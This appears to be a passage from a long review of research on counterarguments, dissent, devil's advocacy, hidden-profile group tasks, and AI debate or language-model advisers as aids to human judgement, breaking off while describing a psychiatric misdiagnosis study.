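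Averaging your estimate with another person's may work better. When Herzog and Hertwig averaged a student's first estimate with that of a randomly chosen fellow student, the error fell by 7.1% on their original measure. The method works only for quantities, such as the owner's forecasts of next year's sales, and not for choices such as whether to renew or end a contract.

### When counterarguments are hard to find

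*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that asking people for many reasons against a view, in this case ten, has the opposite of the intended effect.

They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that the outcome was always likely. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told most of them an outcome, either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had. Some then listed two ways the other side could have won, and some had to list ten. The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the outcome they had read about. Students in the first column did not learn the outcome.

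| | Outcome unknown | Outcome known, no list | Asked for two | Asked for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (56 students) | 45% | not tested | 55% | 76% |
| Second experiment (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

Students asked for ten thoughts managed about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second. They came up with far more ways for the war to end differently than those asked for two, yet they considered its actual end more likely. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Its typical difficulty rating, on a seven-point scale, was 6 for ten thoughts and 3 for two. People seem to have reasoned that if alternatives were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many. A person defending her own opinion could likewise take her struggle to find objections as a sign that she was right.

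If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when people attribute the difficulty to something else. Sanna and Schwarz reported this result a year later in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*. Students listed 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among students who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

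This evidence has a serious problem. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, reported odd statistical patterns in his data. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* records his eighth retraction. The 2002 paper has not been retracted. But Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) examined nine results from his unretracted papers on this kind of task, including both experiments above, and found that every effect was larger than one standard deviation. Other researchers' effects are typically much smaller, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Sanna's co-author Norbert Schwarz replied that he had not been present when the experiments were run, that their pattern matched many other studies, and that he had no reason to doubt it would replicate.

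The reversal is therefore plausible but weakly supported. Even the milder finding, that a short list helps, is doubtful here, since the drop from 58% to 54% in the second experiment could be chance. The experiments with more reliable data didn't set a high quota. Koriat and colleagues' participants wrote as many reasons as they could find, about three per question, and became better calibrated. Among the car experts who heard the high price, those who gave more arguments against it tended to give lower estimates, the reverse of Sanna's pattern, though this too could be chance.

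If the effect is real, people are usually mistaken to infer that their view is right because they struggle to list ten objections to it. Nearly everyone struggles to find ten, whether their view is right or wrong, so the struggle is hardly evidence. Failing to find even one or two is better evidence, especially for someone who knows the subject well. Asking for only a couple of objections is safer whether or not the effect is real, because it takes less effort and avoids the problem.

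### Training people to do it unprompted

A prompt helps only when somebody is there to give it, but training might teach people to correct themselves. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 12 people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with feedback on calibration after every session. Overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, about as much as it fell when people listed all their reasons. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that people had simply learned to state lower confidence. The improvement did not carry over to questions with different content.

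Listing reasons requires no feedback, but it took people about three minutes per question, and they would have to do it every time. Three minutes is reasonable when deciding whether to renew a manager's contract, but too long for most everyday choices.

Other programmes teach people about biases. Siebert and Siebert (2021), in *Correction of misinformation*, review a 2015 experiment by Aczel and co-workers on ten biases. Some participants learned how each bias works, with examples and advice on avoiding it. Others spent about two hours in groups comparing pairs of situations to find the principle each pair shared, which seemed more promising. Knowing that a bias exists may do little for people who don't believe they have it.

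### Reading a counterargument or writing one

Siebert and Siebert also directly compared supplied counterarguments with self-made ones, which few studies have done. They studied what remains of a belief after people learn that the information behind it was false. Their participants read an invented study and two invented case histories about whether firefighters who take risks are better at their job than cautious ones. In a preparatory study with 92 people, opinions started at 5.8 on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no difference. They rose to 7.2 among people whose material favoured risk-takers and fell to 2.3 among people whose material favoured caution. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the material. Beliefs formed this way often survive such a correction, because people have meanwhile thought of their own reasons to think the claim is true.

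In the main experiment, the researchers followed the correction with one of three remedies. Some people read reasons why the original claim might be wrong, which Siebert and Siebert call counter-speech. Others had to explain why the opposite might be true. The rest received training that made them aware of the bias. All three reduced the remaining false belief, but counter-speech worked considerably better.

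This may be because few people know much about firefighting. A writer can make sure the counterargument is a good one, but a participant may produce a weak one or, like some of Koriat and colleagues' volunteers, argue for the wrong side. The participants also had little reason to resist the text, because they had held the belief for only a few minutes. Someone who has defended an opinion for years might dismiss another person's argument and find her own harder to dismiss, but this experiment can't show whether that is true.

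Whether to give people counterarguments or ask them for their own probably depends on who knows more. If the shop owner has never seen the exit interviews, arguing with herself won't tell her what is in them, so someone should send them to her. If she has worked beside the manager for six years, she may know more against him than any former employee does, and a colleague could ask her for two reasons not to renew his contract.

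## Experiments on dissent in decision-making groups

A colleague could argue against the shop owner's manager instead of asking the owner for reasons against him. Psychologists call this genuine dissent if the colleague really prefers somebody else, and devil's advocacy if the owner has told her to criticise the plan whatever she thinks. In the experiments below, the people who argue also make the decision, unlike advocates before a judge. Many of these experiments use tasks with a right answer, which the studies of political opinion lacked.

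### Appointing a critic

In a typical devil's advocacy experiment, half of a small group writes a recommendation and lists the facts and assumptions behind it. The other half criticizes all of this but does not have to propose an alternative. The first half then revises its work until everyone can accept it. In an ordinary meeting, one person can play the critic.

Dialectical inquiry requires more work from the opponents, who reverse the assumptions behind the plan and write a complete rival plan that would make sense if the reversed assumptions were true. Everyone then debates the assumptions, keeps the ones that survive, and builds a joint plan on them. Suppose the owner wants to renew the manager's contract because she assumes he raised sales. A devil's advocate might point out that sales rose at every shop in the street. Colleagues using dialectical inquiry would assume that sales rose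 despite him and draw up a plan to promote the deputy.

Researchers usually compare these methods with consensus, where members talk freely until they agree, or with an expert approach, where people receive one recommendation that nobody has challenged.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk found in a 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. But reading a critique alone is different from arguing with a colleague.

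Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied groups of fast-rising middle managers working on strategic plans. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than consensus groups, and neither method outperformed the other. Members of the groups using these two methods also said they had re-examined their own assumptions more than members of consensus groups did.

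A company strategy has no known right answer, so researchers in this kind of experiment measure quality by how highly judges rate the finished recommendations. These ratings are an outside standard, but a weaker one than a known right answer. Judges might prefer a plan that covers its risks, whether or not it would make more money, and a group is likely to write that kind of plan after a round of criticism.

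Managers who had used these methods were less willing to accept their group's decision than managers in consensus groups, which matters if they have to carry it out. As groups gained experience with any of the three approaches, they decided faster, made better decisions and reacted more favourably.

It is still unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that the experiments favour devil's advocacy while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Both results could be right, because the experiments mostly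 used students, while the field studies used practising managers with a leader present. However, a company that tries dialectical inquiry can't observe what it would have decided without it. Some of the early experiments have problems too. Schweiger and Finger's *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the comparison. Devil's advocacy takes less work, which is a good reason to try it first.

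### Appointed critics and real opponents

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested genuine dissent and devil's advocacy in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. They formed three-person groups in which either all members favoured the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Genuine dissent did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from searching mainly for information that supported their favoured option.

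Confidence seems to explain much of the difference, presumably because people become less sure and search more widely when they find that their colleagues disagree. Hart and colleagues found the reverse among individuals, with more confident people searching less one-sidedly. Perhaps further checking seems pointless to people who are confident because everyone agrees, but not to people who are confident in their own arguments. The experiment measured how groups searched but did not test whether they chose well.

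Charlan Nemeth and colleagues also compared the two kinds of dissent in 2001, and found that real dissenters stimulated better thinking than people playing a role. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, suggest that role-players are less persuasive because they don't believe what they are saying. But listeners also have good reason to treat them differently. If a colleague who knows the manager well wants him gone, her opinion is itself some evidence against him. An appointed critic would object regardless of what she knew, so the owner can learn only from the content of her arguments.

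Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even put more into it. Participants said how they would divide money between two alternatives, then joined three-person groups whose members agreed or disagreed, with or without a devil's advocate. Over several decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

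Less escalation does not always mean a better decision, though. An investment that has lost money can still be the best use of new funds, and a manager who has had a bad year can still be better than any available replacement.

### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows. Suppose the owner, her deputy and her accountant must choose between keeping the manager and hiring an outside applicant. Assume that all facts matter equally. All three know two good things about the manager and one bad thing about the applicant. Each also knows one bad thing about the manager and one good thing about the applicant that the others don't know.

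| | Manager, good minus bad | Applicant, good minus bad | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person knows | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | manager |
| What they know together | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | applicant |

All three arrive at the meeting in favour of the manager. Together they know all the counterarguments, but none of them knows enough to change her mind. If they start by stating their preferences, they may see no reason to discuss the choice further. Even if they do discuss it, any of the three can raise the points in his favour, while only one person can raise each point against him.

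Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used a larger version in which groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points per candidate, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others. In pretests, 87% of students who saw every point picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

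Students in the main experiment studied their sheets, privately named a favourite candidate and handed the sheets in. The experimenters then formed groups whose members either agreed or disagreed about the favourite. Every group had to reach a unanimous decision, and knew that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. The results come from 135 groups.

| Members before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
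|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Those 26% of groups found the right answer while arguing about wrong ones, since no member had started out with it. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three favoured different candidates.

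That result is also the least certain. The difference between 12 successes in 46 groups and 2 in 28 is barely significant by the researchers' test (p = 0.044), and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.065. The experimenters also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, since they needed particular combinations of favourites. This is a bigger concern for the 62%, because a student who picked the best candidate from a sheet that made the other candidates look better may have judged the facts differently from most people, and perhaps argued differently too.

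Groups did best when everyone had all the facts from the start. If the owner already has the exit interviews, sharing them before the meeting will probably help more than inviting someone who disagrees. Dissent is more useful when nobody knows which facts are missing or who has them.

### How disagreement helped

The researchers filmed the discussions and recorded which facts people mentioned. In the table, a bias of 0.5 means people repeated both kinds of fact at the same rate, and a higher number means a more one-sided discussion.

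| | Groups that agreed | Groups that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Share of the facts that anyone mentioned | 54% | 71% |
| Average repetitions of a mentioned fact | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Bias towards repeating facts everyone already knew | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Bias towards repeating facts that supported the speaker's favourite | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Facts members learned from each other, per group | 5.2 | 9.5 |

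One of the groups that agreed exchanged no facts. Its members named their favourites, saw that they matched, and ended the discussion. In three other groups that agreed, nobody said anything about the best candidate.

On average, groups whose members agreed brought up 46% of the facts about the best candidate. This rose to 58% in groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong, and to 77% in groups where one member was right. After the researchers controlled for how much each group had talked about the best candidate, disagreement no longer clearly predicted success. For groups with nobody right, the coefficient for disagreement fell from 0.235 to 0.063. So disagreement seems to help mainly by getting people to talk about an option they would otherwise have ignored.

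People talked more about the best candidate partly because they discussed everything more thoroughly and partly because they were less one-sided. To avoid counting the same remarks twice, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured thoroughness and one-sidedness using only what people said about the other three candidates. When they included both measures in one analysis, only thoroughness still predicted how much a group discussed the best candidate. But they don't conclude that one-sidedness is irrelevant, because in some earlier experiments groups discussed more without deciding better.

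This kind of analysis can't fully establish what caused what, because a group that has begun to suspect that one candidate is best will naturally say more about that candidate.

### When disagreement did not help

Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced this kind of task in 1985, had expected disagreement to help but found no sign that it did. When members of their four-person groups all had the same full information, 83% of groups chose the best option, compared with 18% when the facts were spread among them. Some of the groups with spread facts were meant to agree, with all four members' facts pointing to the same wrong option, and 24% of these groups chose correctly. The others were meant to disagree, with two members' facts pointing to one wrong option and two members' facts to another, and 12% chose correctly.

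Giving people different facts doesn't guarantee they'll prefer different options. A later reanalysis found that members' preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of 57 groups, so the experiment was a weak test of whether disagreement helps. A group split into two equal camps might also behave differently from one with a lone dissenter, because everyone has an ally and so less reason to reconsider. The 2006 experiment can't rule this out, since its groups had three members and couldn't split evenly.

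In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, 50% of groups solved a hidden profile when all three members disagreed, 5% when one member disagreed with the others, and none when all three agreed. But the task had only three options, so whenever all three members disagreed, one of them was right.

An appointed critic can help with hidden profiles too. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The researchers expect less benefit when the best option is more deeply hidden. This is plausible, because a critic who lacks the missing facts can only ask questions and rely on other members to supply them.

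### Disagreement among senior managers

The evidence from companies is much less favourable. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, analysed earlier research on disagreement among senior managers about their firm's strategy. InnovationMap, a Houston business news site, reports that they pooled 78 papers. Nearly all the papers had predicted that such disagreement would help firms, but the combined data suggested that it harmed them.

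Samba and colleagues conclude that disagreement over strategy damages relations among top managers and disrupts how they exchange and combine information. In the pilot experiment, however, disagreement made people exchange more information.

Some of the contrast could reflect reverse causation, since managers of a struggling firm have more to argue about. But laboratory groups also have advantages that management teams lack. The students choosing a pilot could all enter a prize draw if their group was right, so they shared a goal, and they had no department to protect. A marketing director who expects a new strategy to shrink her budget has a reason to keep quiet about facts that support it. People who will work together for years may also be more careful about contradicting each other.

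Rice Business, the business school where one of the researchers worked, advises chief executives to encourage open discussion and to stop vested interests and power from determining the outcome. This advice on making dissent useful seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that companies that follow it do better.

The amount of conflict probably matters as well. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefits of disagreement before a discussion break down quickly as conflict intensifies. Their meta-analysis of 30 studies found that teams that disagreed more about their task generally had worse results. DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty (2013) pooled 45 studies covering 3,218 teams and found that how a team handles conflict predicts its performance separately from how much conflict it has. An owner whose staff already dislike each other might do better to collect their objections privately before the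 meeting.

### Language models as dissenters

Playing devil's advocate may annoy colleagues, and real dissent may damage a person's career, so several research teams have used a language model to present the counterarguments instead.

Chiang and colleagues had 120 groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In most groups, a second AI system, GPT-3.5, acted as devil's advocate, arguing against either the group's majority or the first system's prediction. In some of these groups it asked critical questions only at the start, and in others it responded throughout the discussion.

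Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the AI prediction throughout the discussion produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy compared with having no advocate. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), or about six or seven percentage points if groups were right between 30% and 70% of the time. With four versions tested, one result this close to the usual threshold could easily be due to chance. Arguing against the majority had no detectable effect. The advocate sometimes repeated itself, and some participants decided to ignore it.

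People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest and gave low ratings to the information their teammates provided. So a manager who asks staff whether a meeting with a devil's advocate went well could drop a method that works.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested a language model that drew out facts without dissenting. Their 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event, and each member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o invited quiet members to speak and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. However, 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

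Many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city. Adding up the good and bad points anyone mentioned would have led 63% of the groups with the language model to choose it. But points about the city everyone had first preferred were nearly twice as strongly related to the final choice as points about the best city. In the pilot experiment, every group whose members had all the facts before choosing a favourite was right. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but facts may help more when people learn them before they form a preference.

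A newer experiment had better results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose between candidates for a university post. GPT-5 followed the chat and chose when to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. Its only information about the candidates was what people wrote in the chat. The share of groups in which all three members voted for the best candidate rose from 33% to 57%. The gain was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

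How much of this gain came from dissent is unclear. Nearly everyone received a summary and most also saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The groups also began with some disagreement, because their members' facts pointed to three different candidates. The researchers had told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Once the facts had been shared, participants could count those ratings, whereas the groups choosing a city had to decide how much each fact mattered.

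The scoring may also explain part of the improvement. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the language model. Some groups may therefore have scored better because a holdout joined two members who were already right. This is useful if the group has to agree, but a devil's advocate is meant to challenge consensus.

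*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examined how individuals use advice from a panel of AI systems. When the systems disagreed, people relied less on the majority's advice, but their decisions were not necessarily more accurate.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied people who already disagree but have little power. Each of 24 groups had three "seniors", whose instructions favoured a cautious option, and one "junior", whose instructions favoured a bold one. The junior believed her pay depended on the seniors. Every group held one discussion without AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also secretly send the model her objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

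Juniors were more satisfied when the model produced its own counterarguments. With the secret channel, they participated more in the discussion but felt less safe and less satisfied. This may be because a junior who watches the seniors dismiss her disguised objection learns what they would have thought of it if she had raised it openly.

Overall, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so following the seniors may not have been a mistake. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which also gave juniors an AI devil's advocate, one junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion. Another thought that if the decision was going to be the same anyway, making it without the AI would take less energy.

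## Experiments with a judge who hears both sides

Courts separate arguing from deciding. The groups in the last section had to do both at the same time, even when one member played devil's advocate. Researchers have copied the courts' arrangement in the laboratory, often using questions with known answers, and recently with AI systems as the advocates.

### Opposing advocates in court

In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposing advocates can offset a judge's expectations. College students had to decide whether a man attacked in a tavern had used lawful force against his attacker. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting the force was lawful and 25 suggesting it wasn't. Half the students had first heard a series of similar cases in which the force was mostly unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. In some trials, one person read all 50 statements.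 In others, a prosecutor read the damaging ones and a defence lawyer read the rest.

Students who expected guilt convicted more often when one person presented everything. Among the other students, the number of presenters made no significant difference. In a 1977 *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's work, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what a partisan tells them but are less critical of someone who seems neutral.

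Both groups heard the same facts for both sides, so the experiment shows an effect of having opposed presenters, not of hearing the other side. It also doesn't show that the verdicts improved. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, points out that nobody had established the correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right. He adds that the evidence was perfectly balanced, which is rare in real cases, so even a slight expectation could tip the decision.

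Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that in experiments by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, jurors' early leanings biased how they viewed new evidence. The shoppers who weighed reviews one-sidedly before deciding showed a similar bias.

### How advocates can make a weak case look even

A common objection to adversarial presentation is that a good advocate can make a weak case look about as strong as its opponent's. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) found some support for this. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers. They used points to buy facts about a case, then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Some earned more if their client won, while others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and received pay that didn't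 depend on the verdict.

The partisan lawyers reported almost nothing that hurt their client. They searched harder than the neutral lawyers only when the facts they found were mostly unfavourable. When 25% of those facts favoured their client, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers.

| Lawyers | Facts found, for and against one side | Facts the judge received |
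|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two opposing partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| Two opposing partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | about 60–40 in the partisan's favour |

The change from 25–75 to 36–64 can be enough to change a decision. Suppose a shop owner hears 20 facts about whether her manager has been stealing, starts at even odds, and multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5 for each fact. If 15 facts point to theft and 5 point away from it, she ends up 98% sure he stole. If the manager's defender has worked hard enough to make the split 13 to 7, she ends up 92% sure. If she dismisses people only when she is at least 95% sure, she would dismiss him in the first case but not in the second.

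Lind and colleagues see both a benefit and a drawback in the losing advocate's extra effort. It protects against early facts that happen to be unrepresentative, but if the early facts were representative, it leads the judge to underestimate the stronger side. A judge who knows that the losing side searches harder can allow for it, as the owner could with the letters her deputy had selected.

The experiment ended before any judge decided, so it can't show how many verdicts would change. Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that busy lawyers would behave like this. A lawyer with many cases might neglect a losing one and spend the time on a case she could win.

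### A case for each of the adviser's possible answers

People increasingly start from an adviser's answer instead of their own, and may then look for reasons to accept it. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to see arguments for both answers to a two-choice question. They asked 192 people four of these questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

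Participants first gave their own answer and said how likely it was to be right. They then discussed the question with a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Each person had four questions, and the model had answered three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before the discussion, half the participants also read an argument by the model for each answer.

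| | With both arguments | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 73% | 69% |
| Movement towards the adviser's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and neither group was more accurate than the model alone, which scored 75%. But people who read the arguments followed the adviser less. Someone who at first gave the adviser's answer a 53% chance would typically move to 77% after reading both arguments, and to 85% without them. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments also made people more accurate on the questions the adviser got wrong, though each person faced only one such question.

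The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person assigned to an answer and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer scores 0.04 if it is right (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it is wrong (0.8 squared). Some researchers add the squared gap for the other answer, which doubles every score but doesn't change which group did better.

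The arguments helped people catch the adviser's mistakes but made their Brier scores worse. Both can happen if reading the arguments makes people too unsure of answers that are mostly right. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions with an adviser that is right on 75. The first always follows the adviser, says she is 75% sure each time, and scores 0.19. The second reads both cases, catches ten of the adviser's 25 mistakes, and rejects ten of its correct answers, so she is also right on 75. But having seen a decent argument for each side, she says she is only 60% sure each time, and gets a worse score of 0.21.

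Recchia and colleagues explain their result similarly. The two groups were about equally accurate, but people without the arguments put more trust in the adviser, which was usually right. They warn that the difference might not appear with a less reliable adviser. Unlike in the example, the arguments in their study did not clearly reduce accuracy when the adviser was right.

An earlier experiment did find that drawback. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using an AI explanation for one answer or for both. Two-sided explanations improved accuracy when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the one-sided explanation was right. If the one-sided explanation is right three times in four, two-sided explanations would have to raise accuracy by more than 42 percentage points on the remaining questions to improve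 accuracy overall.

Naming an alternative may help less than arguing for it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI system's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy was 17 points higher than without help when the system's first choice was right, but only 5 points higher when it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

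People might do better with evidence and no argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences for factual errors with help from an AI system. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, showing people its search results and quotations helped when it was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. When people also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. But the evidence stopped helping once people had practised the task. The 2023 experiment also found that two-sided explanations were no more useful overall than the retrieved passages alone.

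### Debates before judges with prior views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

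In 448 sessions, two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random.

| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
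| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate. Its advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges only because the single adviser made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so a person's general outlook did not reliably predict whether they were wrong about a particular claim.

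In the single-adviser sessions, the adviser sometimes argued against the judge's first answer, so these sessions also show the effect of a lone counterargument. The table gives the results for mainstream judges, calculated from the published percentages.

| What the judge heard | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 43% | 13% |
| One adviser, against the judge's answer | 78% | 61% |
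| One adviser, for the judge's answer | 9% | 9% |

The lone counterargument was far more persuasive than the debate, and most judges gave in to it whether they had been right or wrong. Sceptics gave in a little less, but it still corrected 72% of their wrong answers and turned 39% of their right answers into wrong ones. The debate changed fewer minds, but its effect was much more concentrated on judges who had been wrong. A researcher who measured only attitude change would have wrongly ranked the lone counterargument above the debate.

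Debate also improved probability scores here, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for the single adviser. Recchia and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their advisers were more reliable. Trusting an adviser who is right 75% of the time helps even when the listener understands nothing. Here the adviser was right only about half the time, so people who trusted it became confident without good reason.

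### Questions on which people started near chance

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. About half of their 507 participants started with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two specific statements on the subject, read one debate or questioned one adviser, and chose again.

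Among people who read a debate and then decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among those with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the group had only 92 people, and their initial accuracy was so low that guessing again would have been expected to raise it to about 50%. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the single-adviser group's, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

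Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with other people or with AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54% before the discussions began, though neither rise was significant on its own. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is better evidence that the debates helped. The discussions then raised accuracy very little further.

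After a debate, people were more often right when they were more confident. About 61% of all their judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. By contrast, the single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate.

It is less clear whether the benefit extends beyond the exact question debated. When people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, 58% were right, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject-matter expert checked them.

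### When the true side is easier to defend

Whether a debate improves accuracy depends partly on how many judges start out wrong, as with the shop owners' preliminary choices, and partly on whether the true side is easier to defend.

If the advocates are equally persuasive, a debate can make judges doubt their first answers without helping them find the right one. Suppose 30% of judges switch sides, whatever they first thought. If 48 in 100 start out right, 49 finish right, but if 64 start out right, only 56 do. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% in one and from 63% to 70% in the other, which suggests that the advocates for the truth had an advantage.

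Even with that advantage, a debate helps only if fewer than about 76 in 100 judges start out right, based on the rates for mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment. Someone who accepts every answer from an adviser who is right 75% of the time is already right almost that often. The rates would differ between tasks, but this may be why Recchia and colleagues found better detection of the adviser's mistakes but no clear gain overall.

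The truth is probably easier to defend when advocates can point to facts that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. But in a 2023 experiment, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment also had reference sources to cite, while participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment had no outside source to check the model against.

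Letting people check for themselves is not a complete solution, though. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people saw an AI system's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Nobody had argued to them for the other answer.

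## Studies of doctors, investigators, analysts and investors

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or volunteers judging something outside their own work, though some were managers, mechanics or car dealers. People who make decisions for a living might do better, because they have seen many similar cases and their mistakes have serious consequences, or worse, if experience makes them too sure of their first impression.

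### A misleading psychiatric case

In *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses* (2011), Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues gave the same written case to 75 psychiatrists from three hospitals and 75 medical students. The case describes a 65-year-old man who arrives heavily sedated after a suspected overdose of sleeping pills. The next day he says he is normally cheerful but has lately been sad and often close to tears. Participants had to choose between a preliminary diagnosis of a severe depressive episode and one of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers had written the case to suggest depression, although the correct diagnosis, checked with six experts, was Alzheimer's. Of the psychiatrists, 97% chose depression.

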